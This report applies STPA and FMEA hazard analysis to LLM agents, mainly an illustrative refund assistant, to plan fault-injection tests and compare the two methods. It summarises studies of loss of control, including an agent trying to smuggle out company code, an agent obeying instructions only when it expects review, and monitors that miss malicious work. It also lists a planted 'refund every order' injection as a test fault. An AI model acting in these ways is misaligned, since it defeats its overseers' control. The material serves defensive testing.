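Most published uses of STPA on language models concern loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses an LLM agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to smuggle out the company's code. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented agent that reads suspects' chats for an intelligence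 agency and flags bomb plots. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies a generic coding agent at an AI company, reconstructed from public documents.

All three analyses include people who stop an agent too late. In Mylius's scenario, the security team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown because of pressure to finish important research. Carlucci and colleagues trace a late stop command to a slow decision procedure or to a warning that is held up before it reaches the person who needs it. A tester could inject the second fault by delaying an alert, then count the agent's actions until the alert arrives. Pressure from managers is harder to inject and would probably require an exercise with real staff.

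Some scenarios translate into faults almost word for word. In one that Mylius describes, a bug stops a command from resetting the agent's memory, and nothing confirms that the reset worked. To inject the matching fault, a tester would report a successful reset and leave the memory intact. Mylius lists the ineffective reset as an unsafe control action, although under Leveson and Thomas's definitions it is a command that wasn't carried out. The tester would inject the same fault under either classification.

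Other scenarios have no obvious fault, such as a late message or a broken component. Barrett and colleagues imagine that the chat-monitoring agent can predict which of its decisions people will check, and follows its instructions only for those. A tester would have to replace the agent with a stand-in that behaves this way and see whether the human overseers notice.

Carlucci and colleagues had an LLM write scenarios for every unsafe control action in all four of Thomas's classes. The scenarios were too detailed to work with, so a separate instance of the LLM grouped them into general patterns. Of the 35 patterns they list, 16 concern the information that reaches a controller or the path of its command, where a tester can often intercept a message. In one of these, an engineer removes a permission but the agent keeps using an old stored credential. Another ten concern the controller's own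 decisions, such as overtrusting an agent that has done well so far. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using an LLM can skew which scenarios an analysis considers, and they call their list a set of candidates.

Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA more loosely for their calendar agent, going from losses to requirements without listing unsafe control actions. They then wrote rules that software could enforce. One rule bars emails that contain information private from the recipient. Another makes the agent email every attendee directly after it changes an event. They checked the approach in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser searches all possible runs up to a set length. The analyser found leaks without the rules and none with them. This guarantee depends on correct labels for private data, so a medical appointment labelled "public" would be a good fault to inject.

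| Analysis | What came out | Test afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mylius | 18 hazards; 15 example unsafe control actions for four commands; four loss scenarios | None |
| Barrett and colleagues | Four unsafe control actions; more than a dozen loss scenarios | None |
| Carlucci and colleagues | 22 unsafe control actions for seven commands; about 250 loss scenarios | None |
| Doshi and colleagues | Two requirements, each with a matching rule | Formal model only |

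None of these studies injected a fault into a working agent, so they don't show how many of the scenarios would occur. The counts are also a poor measure of thoroughness. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) reports 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios for a fully automated car, or about five scenarios per action. The LLM that Carlucci and colleagues used wrote about eleven per action, for a control structure with only three controllers.

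### Tasks without clear contexts

An order is either inside the return window or outside it, but much of what people ask language models to do is vaguer, and a critic could object that such tasks have no clear contexts to put in a table. Some published entries support this objection. For example, Carlucci and colleagues list stopping an agent that is "operating normally" as unsafe, but a tester would struggle to write a check for normal operation.

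Doshi and colleagues accept this for general-purpose agents, whose scope is too wide for anyone to state precise safety requirements, and recommend building agents for one task instead. The refund assistant's conversations may be vague, for example, but its payment command has an exact amount and recipient, and the shop can lose money only through that command. The team therefore needs clear contexts only for the commands that can do harm.

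Even a narrow task requires some judgement, such as whether a scratched box counts as "damaged" under the policy. The tester can avoid the problem by writing cases with a known answer, such as a shattered mug and an intact one. The team can also add "unclear" as a third value for whether an order is valid, and require the agent to pass unclear cases to a person. With this value and "payment in progress", the context table has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 rows. Similarly, in Doshi and colleagues' scheme, a tool can mark data as personal, not personal or "unsure", and "unsure" can trigger a request for the user's confirmation.

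A numerical score can make a context look clearer than it is. One of Mylius's unsafe control actions is failing to request a human audit when the agent's work reaches a set suspicion score. The score comes from a monitoring model that may be wrong, so this context excludes malicious work that scores low. Because a context must describe the true state, the entry should refer to malicious work, whatever its score. A tester can meet that condition by planting work known to be malicious.

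The objection is strongest for the agent's replies to customers. An agent could word its questions so discouragingly that a customer with a valid claim gives up, which leaves an owed refund unpaid (H2). The tester has no date or amount to check the replies against, so people would have to rate them, and they might well disagree about which were discouraging.

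## Listing and scoring component failures with FMEA

An FMEA of the refund assistant starts from its components instead of its commands. Each entry names a component and a way it can fail, which gives a tester a possible injection point and fault type. The team scores each possible failure to decide which ones need attention first.

### Filling in the worksheet

*Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) describes the worksheet column by column. The team first writes down a component's function, such as "give the agent the current refund rule". It then lists failure modes, which are ways the component can fail to perform that function. For each one, the team adds its effect, its possible causes and the controls already in place. Some controls make the cause less likely, and others detect the cause or the failure after it happens.

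Barsalou points out that the same event can be a cause, a failure mode or an effect, depending on which level of the system the analyst is examining. A wrong delivery date is an effect of the bug in the database's code, a failure mode of the database, and a cause of the agent's mistaken proposal. The team therefore has to choose a level before it starts. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applies FMEA and STPA to developing image generators, warns that results can differ drastically with the scope of the analysis.

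The rows below treat each component of the refund assistant as one item. Like the scores that follow, they are illustrative.

| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Possible cause | Current control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM agent | Gives a fluent explanation for a wrong amount | Shop pays too much (H1) or too little (H2) | Agent overlooks a discount | Checking model compares the amount with the order |
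| Policy search | Returns a rule that the shop has replaced | Agent pays or refuses under the old rule (H1, H2) | Old document still in the search index | Checking model, which searches the same index |
| Checking model | Approves every proposal | Agent's mistakes up to $200 go straight to payment (H1) | New model version ignores part of its instructions | Weekly refund report |
| Memory | Returns another customer's notes | Agent reveals private data in its reply (H4) | Two customers share a phone number | Customer complaints |
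| Payment tool | Returns an error and pays nothing | Refund arrives late (H2) | Bank connection is down | Error message; agent tries again |

The second row shows a limit of the checking model. The model does its own policy lookup, but an old rule in the index would mislead both models.

The team then rates each row on three scales from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. Severity measures how bad the effect is, occurrence measures how often the cause arises, and detection measures how likely the controls are to miss the failure. Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number (RPN), which ranges from 1 to 1,000.

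The detection scale is easy to get backwards because a high number means the failure is hard to detect. Rismani and colleagues printed the scale in reverse in their outline of FMEA, so a team that followed their version would give the lowest detection scores to the failures that are hardest to detect.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gives a wrong amount | 6 | 6 | 6 | 216 |
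| Policy search returns an old rule | 5 | 4 | 9 | 180 |
| Checking model approves everything | 8 | 2 | 9 | 144 |
| Memory returns another customer's notes | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Payment tool returns an error | 3 | 7 | 1 | 21 |

Standard severity scales come from manufacturing. Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria* gives a 1 to a failure the customer probably won't notice, while a 7 or 8 might mean the product doesn't work. The shop would need its own scale, with failures involving private data rated near the top.

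*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) offers four criteria for rating the severity of agent failures: how far the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether anyone could detect the failure before it did harm. The first three would work well for the shop. Adding the fourth would count detectability twice in an RPN, which already includes a separate detection rating.

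### The flaw in the product score

The wrong amount (6 × 6 × 6) and the misdirected notes (9 × 3 × 8) both score 216. A wrong amount might cost the shop a few dollars, while misdirected notes could reveal a customer's home address to a stranger.

The two scores match because the RPN multiplies ranks as if they were quantities, but a severity of 9 isn't one and a half times as bad as a 6. Suppose one refund in 50 is wrong by $15, and one conversation in 20,000 discloses private data at a cost of $50,000. Over 10,000 refund conversations, the wrong amounts would cost $3,000 and the disclosures an average of $25,000.

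Manufacturers have known about this problem for a long time. Quality Digest (2020) describes an older rule that any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needs attention, whatever its RPN. In 2019, the American and German car industry groups AIAG and VDA went further and published a joint handbook that replaces the RPN with "action priority" tables, according to AIAG. The team looks up its three ratings in a table that gives severity the most weight, then occurrence, then detection. The answer is high, medium or low:

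- High: the team must improve its controls, or record why the existing ones are enough.
- Medium: the team should do one or the other.
- Low: the team may leave the controls as they are.

In the version of the table that Barsalou prints, the misdirected notes are high priority. The wrong amount, the old rule and the failed checking model are medium, and the payment error is low.

Barsalou compared the two methods on 10,000 simulated combinations of ratings. Of these, 5,141 had an RPN of 100 or more, the cutoff for action, while 3,199 were high priority in the tables. The cutoff missed 249 of the high-priority combinations. For example, a failure with severity 9, occurrence 6 and detection 1 is a high priority, but its RPN is 54. Another 625 combinations met the cutoff but were low priority in the tables. These proportions wouldn't hold for a real product, because the simulation made every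 rating equally common. Barsalou used the cutoff only for the comparison and advises against one in practice.

### What learned components change

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers LLM agents harder to assess than rule-based software, because the model is unpredictable and its mistakes compound as the agent acts on them. An FMEA team has to write its own definition of failure, because a learned component has no written specification.

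In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) propose a demanding definition of failure. They count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, and they count a system as successful if it recognises that it lacks support for an answer and asks a person. Under this definition, a refund agent fails if it misreads both the price and the discount but gets the right $40 by luck. The definition is useful because the same agent will probably get the next order wrong. But it is hard to apply, since a model's stated reasoning may not be how it reached its answer, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge.

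How often a learned component fails also depends on its input. Suppose the agent gets the amount wrong on 1 percent of ordinary orders and 20 percent of orders with two discounts. If 5 percent of orders have two discounts, it is wrong on 1.95 percent of orders overall. During a sale, when 40 percent of orders have two discounts, it is wrong on 8.6 percent. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) gives its worst occurrence rating to failures that happen more than 5 percent of the time. On that scale, the sale would move the agent to the worst rating without any change to the model. The team would do better to give orders with two discounts their own row, so that the tester also knows which orders to use.

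The detection scale in the same paper has a similar problem. Its worst category covers any failure with at least a 20 percent chance of going undetected, so a checking model that misses 30 percent of wrong amounts would get the same rating as one that misses all of them. A team working with LLMs needs finer steps at the worst end of the scale.

Even a carefully measured failure rate can go out of date if the supplier changes the LLM or the refund team rewrites a policy. Pan and colleagues recommend recording every change to a model, prompt or tool and retesting whatever it affects. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews programs that learn to predict RPNs from past records, but a new agent has few such records.

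The hardest problem is that FMEA considers one failure at a time. Barsalou lists among its weaknesses that it overlooks failures that need several events to happen together. For example, a checking model that approves everything does no harm while the agent's proposals are correct, so strictly its severity should be 1. The table's score of 8 makes sense only if the agent makes its usual mistakes at the same time.

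The problem gets worse if the agent and the checking model run on the same LLM. Suppose the agent proposes a wrong amount in 4 percent of cases, and the checking model misses 10 percent of wrong amounts in general. If their mistakes are independent, a wrong amount gets through in 0.4 percent of cases. But if the LLM misreads a discount as the agent, it may well misread it again as the checker. If the checking model misses 70 percent of the agent's mistakes, a wrong amount gets through in 2.8 percent of cases. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components unless there is evidence that they fail independently.

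A simple remedy is to give the shared LLM its own row in the FMEA table, listing its effects on both the agent and the checking model. The matching test would switch both to another model version at the same time. Testing them separately would miss the combined failure.

### ML FMEA and the development pipeline

The most developed adaptation of FMEA covers how a team builds a model. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) treats machine learning as a production process and the model as its product. It divides the process into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the deployed model. A template lists failure modes, causes and recommended practices for each step.

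The template adapts four columns of a standard process FMEA and leaves the ratings and the RPN unchanged. It also uses guide words, short prompts that help a team think of failures. For the step that prepares training data, "missing" suggests badly handled gaps in the data, "incorrect" suggests wrong scaling, and "too little" suggests inputs that leave out useful information.

Some of the paper's recommended practices don't fit the failures listed beside them. For example, for a wrong choice of algorithm, it recommends automatically tuning the model's settings, which would only produce a well-tuned version of the wrong algorithm. At *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), hosted by Torc, the self-driving vehicle company where several of the authors work, Schmitt suggested the better practice of training two or three kinds of model and comparing them. A team should treat the template as a source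 of questions and check the answers itself.

The method fits the refund assistant's input classifier, which the shop trains itself. If the people who label its training messages mark complaints about missing parcels as delivery questions, the classifier learns to do the same, and those customers' refund requests never reach the agent. A speaker at the Torc event noted that analysts often blame such a failure on too little training data, when the real cause may be systematic labelling errors, which more data with the same errors wouldn't fix.

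A tester could inject this fault in the training data or in the running product. Relabelling some training messages and retraining the classifier would show whether the shop's data checks catch the errors. Changing the classifier's label in the running product takes much less work, but it tests only how the rest of the assistant handles a wrong label.

At the Torc event, the authors explained that ML FMEA takes its severity ratings from an FMEA of the whole system, and that a team still needs a separate hazard analysis. The shop, for example, can't say how serious a labelling error is until it knows what happens to a mislabelled message.

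The 2025 paper was conceptual and included no scored example. A follow-up by Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026), *The ML FMEA in Action*, applies the method to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. It adds a "Step Zero" for defining the problem and analysing system-level hazards, and another step for producing the correct answers or reward signals that a model learns from. Because the general rating criteria had proved ambiguous, it also replaces them with ones written for machine learning.

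### FMEA for agents in operation

The AI-FMEA that Pan and colleagues propose covers the finished product. It sorts failures into four levels, shown here with examples from the refund assistant:

| Level | What fails | Refund assistant example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technical component | Policy search returns an old rule |
| 2 | The agent's working loop | Agent trusts an outdated note, or retries a payment without limit |
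| 3 | The agent's conduct | Agent pays $250 without approval |
| 4 | The network of agents, or its oversight | Agent and checking model make the same mistake |

One incident can involve several levels. An outdated note (level 2) might lead the agent to pay without approval (level 3), and a tester who looked only at the note would miss the more serious failure.

Pan and colleagues list twelve failure modes, each with typical causes, signs that would reveal it and controls that would limit it. They give no numerical ratings, so the list doesn't rank the failure modes. The signs are the most useful column for fault injection. A failing tool should produce a burst of tool errors and longer runs, for example, and an unsupported answer may lack citations or contradict its sources. A tester can inject the failure and check whether the shop's monitoring detects the expected sign.

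Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, use FMEA later still, to sort problems that monitors find in a running agent. They replace the detection rating with exposure, meaning how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. That makes sense because a monitor has already detected these problems. But their experiment tested only the severity rating.

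They tried the method on an early-stage agent that checks company accounts. They made 120 sets of invented financial documents and put one error, such as a wrong total, into each of 100 sets. They also ran the agent on clean versions of those 100 sets. The monitors' findings looked the same with and without the errors. Two defects in the agent hid any difference. It read every document as an invoice, and the part that should have compared documents received nothing to compare.

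The result shows why the team should first run the product without faults and confirm that it can do its job. If the refund assistant's order lookup always returned nothing, the agent would treat correct and corrupted orders alike, and a tester might mistakenly conclude that it can handle wrong dates.

The method sent only 243 of 10,453 findings to people, and 220 of those came from a mistake in the simulator, which counted hidden system files as documents. The split between findings that went to people and those that didn't also exactly matched the severity that Boston and colleagues had assigned to each monitor in advance. The experiment therefore shows that the method can reduce people's workload, but not that it picks out the most serious problems.

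### Guide words and user groups

A team that fills in failure modes from memory tends to list the ones it has already seen. Guide words make the search more systematic. They come from HAZOP, a method that chemical engineers developed to find hazards by imagining deviations from a design.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP to machine learning as a method called HILLS. The analyst combines guide words with parts of the system at three levels: the whole system, the development of the model, and the inside of the model. The paper's example is an underwater robot that finds its own dock. Combining "no" with the camera data identifies a failure in which the robot gets no data from the camera and follows an erratic path.

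HILLS gives some of the old words new meanings. "More" and "less", which once described volumes of material, now refer to amounts of data. It also adds five words: wrong, invalid, incomplete, perturbed (altered by an attacker) and incapable (impossible to label). Most of them translate directly into faults. Here they are for the text that the policy search returns:

| Guide word | Fault to inject |
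|---|---|
| No | Return an empty result |
| More | Return 20 documents, with the right rule near the end |
| Wrong | Return the rule for another product |
| Invalid | Return a rule that contradicts the agent's instructions |
| Incomplete | Cut off the rule before its exceptions |
| Perturbed | Add a planted instruction to refund every order in full |

Guide words produce many candidates but don't rank them, so the team still needs severity ratings. The HILLS paper also tries to trace causes between levels by matching guide words, but notes that this works only if the experts choose the same word for the same problem. It suggests a network of probabilities as an alternative, though the probabilities in its example are only illustrative.

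Another adaptation, *FMEA-AI* (Li and Chignell, 2022), extends the worksheet to identify which user groups a failure affects and to rate the likelihood and severity of unfair outcomes. It defines fairness as satisfying people's claims in proportion.

An average can hide a failure of this kind. Suppose the input classifier misses 2 percent of refund requests overall, but 1 percent of those from the 90 percent of customers who write fluent English and 11 percent of those from the rest. A single row would give the classifier a modest occurrence rating, while separate rows for the two groups would show the second group's higher miss rate. The tester should inject faults into conversations with both groups.

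The team also needs the ordinary severity rating, because proportional treatment can still leave customers underpaid. If the shop owes two customers $40 and $80 and pays each of them half, it has treated them proportionally but still owes them $20 and $40.

### Using the detection rating to choose injections

A poor detection rating means that the team expects its controls to miss a failure. This is dangerous in service because the failure can continue until a customer complains or someone happens to notice. It also means that the shop's records contain little evidence about the failure. Suppose the shop discovers two wrong amounts a month. The real number is four if its controls catch half of all wrong amounts, but 20 if they catch one in ten. The shop can't tell which is right from its records alone, so uncertainty about detection makes the occurrence rating uncertain too.

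Fault injection can measure how often the checking model catches errors, because the tester knows which runs contain a fault. Suppose the tester changes the amount in 30 proposals and the checking model rejects 15. Its true rejection rate for such errors is then probably between one third and two thirds. The team would learn much less from injecting 30 payment errors, because everyone already expects the agent to see the error message.

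Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests, including injected faults, where they will be most informative, because random testing may rarely reach the most dangerous conditions. They don't mention the detection rating in this context, but it is a reasonable guide to choosing where to test.

The order for injecting faults should therefore differ from the order for fixing them. Action priority tables give detection the least weight, but for injection it should rank below severity and above occurrence, because the tester doesn't have to wait for the failure to happen. The checking model that approves everything has only the fourth-highest RPN, mainly because the team thinks this failure is rare. It should still be one of the first faults to inject, because it has a severity of 8 and a detection rating of 9.

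A rating of 10 can be an exception, because if the shop has no control for a failure, injecting it will only confirm that nothing catches it. The team should add a control first and then inject the failure to test that control.

Good detection ratings need occasional checks too, since they may be based on an untested assumption. The payment tool's rating of 1 is right only if a failed payment always produces an error message. If the tool can report a refund as paid when no money has moved, that is a separate failure mode with a much worse rating, and the team might not realize it belongs on the worksheet until they inject it.

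## Choosing STPA, FMEA or both, and who should do the analysis

A team with only a few days before testing starts may have to choose between STPA and FMEA. In the refund assistant, STPA revealed the double payment and FMEA revealed the checking model that approves everything, but a careful analyst might have found either problem with either method. The choice depends on how much each method adds for the time it takes, and the studies that compare them are small.

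### Both methods on one AI product

*Beyond the ML Model* comes closest to a direct comparison of the two methods on an AI product. Researchers from McGill University and Google applied both to a text-to-image tool. They held workshops with 15 artists who used such tools and interviewed 8 people who had developed or evaluated them. They then used each method to analyse three scopes: the preparation of the training data; the image model together with one classifier for prompts and another for finished images; and a filmmaker's use of the product to make a storyboard for a client. One researcher led all six analyses and spent 10 to 12 hours on each.

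| Scope | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Integrated product | 14 | 16 |
| Filmmaker's use | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals don't show that the methods are equally thorough, because the researchers chose how much to analyse in each case. For the training data, they examined four of the six commands in their diagram, and for the filmmaker, they applied FMEA to three of the seven steps. The columns also count different things. A failure mode such as "the prompt classifier rejects harmless prompts" is almost ready to inject, but for an unsafe control action, analysts must first find a cause that they can inject.

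Some findings came up in both analyses. For example, a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. The researchers knew of no earlier report of this problem.

Only the STPA found problems between teams. The team that sets ethical requirements might tell the product team what to filter when it is too late to build the filter. The product team might also set poor limits for the image model because the team never sees which images the final classifier blocks. The researchers found these problems because they had drawn the teams as controllers. An FMEA that included "hand over the filtering requirements" as a step would probably have revealed the late handover too.

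A tester can't inject a late handover into software, or a client telling the filmmaker too late what the video should contain, because these happen in meetings and emails before the product runs. The tester can inject only the consequence of such a delay, for instance by switching off a prompt filter that the team might not finish in time and checking whether the image classifier catches what gets through. Testing the delay itself would take a staff exercise in which someone holds back a requirement and the organisers see whether the release goes ahead.

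The shop would face the same limit if its lawyers changed the return policy and the refund team heard about it a week late. Running the agent on the old policy would show the effects of the delay, but not why it happened.

The comparison has other weaknesses. For each scope, the same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other. Nobody on the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The researchers checked their findings only against published work, so it is still unknown whether the predicted failures would occur when faults are injected.

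### Comparisons outside AI

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) studied a system that warns drivers of a collision and brakes if they don't react. Sulaman had done the STPA for an earlier paper. Beer, who had 20 years' experience in industry, did the FMEA without looking at Sulaman's results. They didn't time the work precisely but thought the two analyses had taken about the same time.

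The STPA produced 22 hazards and the FMEA 21. Eleven of the STPA hazards matched FMEA entries, leaving 11 hazards only in the STPA and 8 only in the FMEA. A diagram in the paper shows 9 STPA-only hazards instead of 11, apparently because two STPA hazards each matched two FMEA entries.

The STPA contained some hazards that the FMEA did not, such as a false signal that makes the car brake for no reason. Only the FMEA contained a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which tied for the highest risk priority number on Beer's worksheet. A team that used only STPA would therefore have missed one of the problems that the FMEA ranked as most urgent.

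Software errors and component failures made up most of the hazards found only by STPA and most of those found only by FMEA, so the methods differed less in the kinds of hazard they found than STPA's supporters might expect. The STPA did give more detailed causes, including delayed signals as well as missing ones, which helps a tester choose a specific fault type.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a hazard to the combinations of events that could cause it. Three groups of seven students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system, and each group used each method once, on a different system. On average, groups using STPA produced 44 percent of the safety requirements, those using FMEA 33 percent and those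 using fault tree analysis 23 percent. STPA took 116 minutes on average and FMEA 94.

These percentages add up to 100, so either no two groups found the same requirement or the total counted duplicates separately. The second is likelier, since all three groups analysed the same systems. In that case, the percentages show how much each group wrote, not the share of possible requirements it found. The STPA groups wrote about 36 percent more than the FMEA groups but took 23 percent longer, so their output per minute was only about 10 percent higher. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also develop STPA software, which gives them some interest in the result.

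The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which developed neither STPA nor FMEA, sponsored a comparison of six approaches for digital controls in nuclear plants. According to a summary by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), no single approach was enough and analysts had to combine several. The four main approaches included STPA and two forms of FMEA, one starting from components and the other from effects.

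Leveson and Thomas make a much stronger claim for STPA in their handbook. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025), they describe it as quicker than traditional methods and able to find more causes. They both helped develop STPA, so they have a professional stake in its success. Sulaman and colleagues point out that STPA's developers also took part in the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. One of those comparisons, on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, reported that STPA had identified every cause in the older analyses and more.

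In another comparison that favoured STPA, Leveson and her colleagues reworked the aircraft brake example from ARP 4761, an aviation safety guideline, and reported that STPA identified hazards the guideline's process had left out. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014), a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one participant noted that Leveson and her colleagues had compared STPA with a worked example. Another agreed that traditional methods need to improve but was wary of generalising from the result. That caution seems right, because people write worked examples to teach a procedure and have little reason to list every hazard.

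The evidence only partly supports the handbook's claim. Analysts seem to get more detailed causes from STPA, and they may find more hazards. But the students took longer with STPA than with FMEA, and in Beer's study, FMEA caught eight hazards that STPA missed.

### What a full analysis costs

Each analysis in *Beyond the ML Model* took 10 to 12 hours, but these were illustrations that the researchers themselves call incomplete. A full analysis takes much longer. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA of one service. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Preventing that many incidents would easily justify the effort, but the judgement was made in hindsight, and Thomas was one of the two authors who reported it.

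Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewees' first impression was that both methods would give their work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. A team will do more good by finishing a small analysis before release than a thorough one afterwards.

### Whether two teams would agree

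None of these comparisons had two teams repeat the same analysis with the same method. In the student experiment, only one group used each method on each system. *A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method* (2021) used two independent teams on a design for an autonomous ship, but each team used a different method, so any difference between their results could have come from the people or the method.

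Analysts are likely to disagree when they use FMEA. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* points out that FMEA teams often find failure modes by brainstorming, so the results depend on who takes part. It adds that the work becomes speculative when a technology has no history of failures, as with a new agent. Multiplying the ratings magnifies small differences. If one analyst rates a failure 5 on all three scales and another rates it 6, the risk priority numbers are 125 and 216.

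STPA has no ratings to disagree about, but two teams can draw different control structures and so examine different commands.

Sulaman and colleagues thought that FMEA required experience to identify failure modes and judge their risk, while STPA required little experience. They based this on Sulaman's impression of STPA and Beer's impression of FMEA. The students' ratings give some support to this view. Most of the students had little experience of safety analysis, but after two hours' training in each method they rated STPA about as easy to use as FMEA.

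Knowing the product probably matters more than having experience with the method. *Beyond the ML Model* recommends that people who know one component or process well do the FMEA, and that people who can see across models and teams do the STPA. At the shop, the engineer who maintains the policy search and the refund manager are likely to know different things. The engineer may know that old documents stay in the index for a day, which belongs in an FMEA row. The manager may know that approvers handle 200 requests in a shift, which belongs in an STPA scenario.

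A team can roughly measure how well its analysts agree, and estimate how many loss scenarios they missed, by having two people analyse the same command separately. Suppose one person finds 20 scenarios for the payment command, a colleague finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The colleague found half of the first person's scenarios, which suggests that the colleague's list contains about half of all the scenarios, so there are about 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because both people tend to find the obvious scenarios.

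Deciding which entries match can change the result a great deal. When Tetteh and colleagues compared analyses by different LLMs, matching entries by shared words gave agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than matching them by meaning. The two analysts should therefore go through their lists together before concluding that they disagree.

### Drafts written by language models

An LLM can draft an STPA in minutes, which is tempting because the method produces so much text. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

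They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for an aircraft braking example from the STPA handbook. Reviewers familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the scenarios to be both correct and useful. In two earlier studies they cite, at most about half of an LLM's output was correct.

The score of 49 is too high. The prompt included hazards from other systems, such as a satellite and a nuclear plant, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned hazards like these, including "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection." The reviewers accepted all 22, even though Raeisdanaei and colleagues had defined scenarios as incorrect if they don't pertain to the system or its environment. Without those 22, only 27 of the 50 scenarios were correct and useful, which is close to the earlier results.

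Nobody measured which hazards GPT-4o had missed, and the handbook may have been in its training data. Current models are far more capable and would probably write better scenarios. But a stronger model doesn't fix a review that misses errors such as a satellite appearing in an analysis of aircraft brakes.

GPT-4o was more convincing as a checker. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave it 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the handbook and asked which were linked. It found every link that the handbook lists and some that the handbook omits. At least one of the extra links was clearly right, since exposing a bystander to radiation can cause physical injury.

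Tetteh and colleagues tested newer models in July 2026 by having their STPA tool analyse itself. They had written 21 principles for producing a good analysis and 8 for running such a tool safely, for example by logging every call to the LLM. They counted how many appeared in the analyses. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 18 of the 21 and all 8. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini together covered 12 of the 21 and 3 of the 8.

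This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt contained all 29 principles and the stronger models may have just been better at using them. The measure also seems unstable, since the weaker pair covered 6 of the 8 safety principles instead of 3 when Tetteh and colleagues removed the principles from the prompt. A program scored the analyses by searching for keywords, and no safety engineers scored them for comparison.

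The choice of model also greatly affected the length of the analysis. On three conventional systems, including an infusion pump, GPT-4o wrote an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 183. Repeated runs of the same model differed much less. A long list may therefore be due more to the model than to the dangers of the product.

Tetteh and colleagues ran a test that is more useful for a team writing its own prompts. They tried to provoke bad analyses, for example with requests that invited the LLM to make up safety standards. Adding the 21 principles to the prompt raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The team should tell the LLM exactly what a good entry contains, such as all four types of unsafe control action and a stated level of confidence.

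The case for automating FMEA ratings is weaker. Raeisdanaei and colleagues describe LASAR, a tool in which an LLM suggests ratings for how severe hazards in cars are, how often drivers are exposed to them and how well drivers could control them. Its developers reported that safety engineers found it useful in a small case study, but that doesn't show the ratings were right. Raeisdanaei and colleagues doubt that LLMs can reason well about severity.

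If a program that learns ratings from old worksheets matches the ratings of past teams, it may have learned their mistakes too. The shop could test an LLM's occurrence ratings against failures it has already counted, such as payment errors in its logs. Severity is a judgement about what the shop and its customers could lose, so people should set it.

An LLM is most useful after the team has made its own list. Someone can then ask it for missing entries and check each suggestion against the control structure. Starting with the LLM's draft would save more time, but a person reading 183 plausible entries may not notice what is missing.

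### A rule for choosing

Teams should choose which method to use first based on the kind of product, and how detailed to make the analysis based on the time available. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), from the self-driving car company, lists both methods and describes STPA as important for complex systems, where components can interact in ways that are easy to miss. Teams building simpler products may not need STPA.

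| Product | With two or three days | With several weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Only supplies information, such as an image generator | FMEA of the steps that users depend on most | Add an STPA that includes the teams who set filters and approve releases |
| Takes actions, such as paying refunds | STPA of the command that could do the most harm | STPA of every command, then FMEA of the components that appear in its scenarios |
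| Takes actions that could injure someone | STPA of the most dangerous command, with release delayed until the team has done more | Both methods, by different people who compare lists afterwards |

The same classifier can belong in the first row or the second, depending on how the product uses its output. If the shop's input classifier only suggests a label to a member of staff, an FMEA is a sensible start. If the label decides whether a customer's request reaches the refund agent, the team should treat the label as a command and use STPA.

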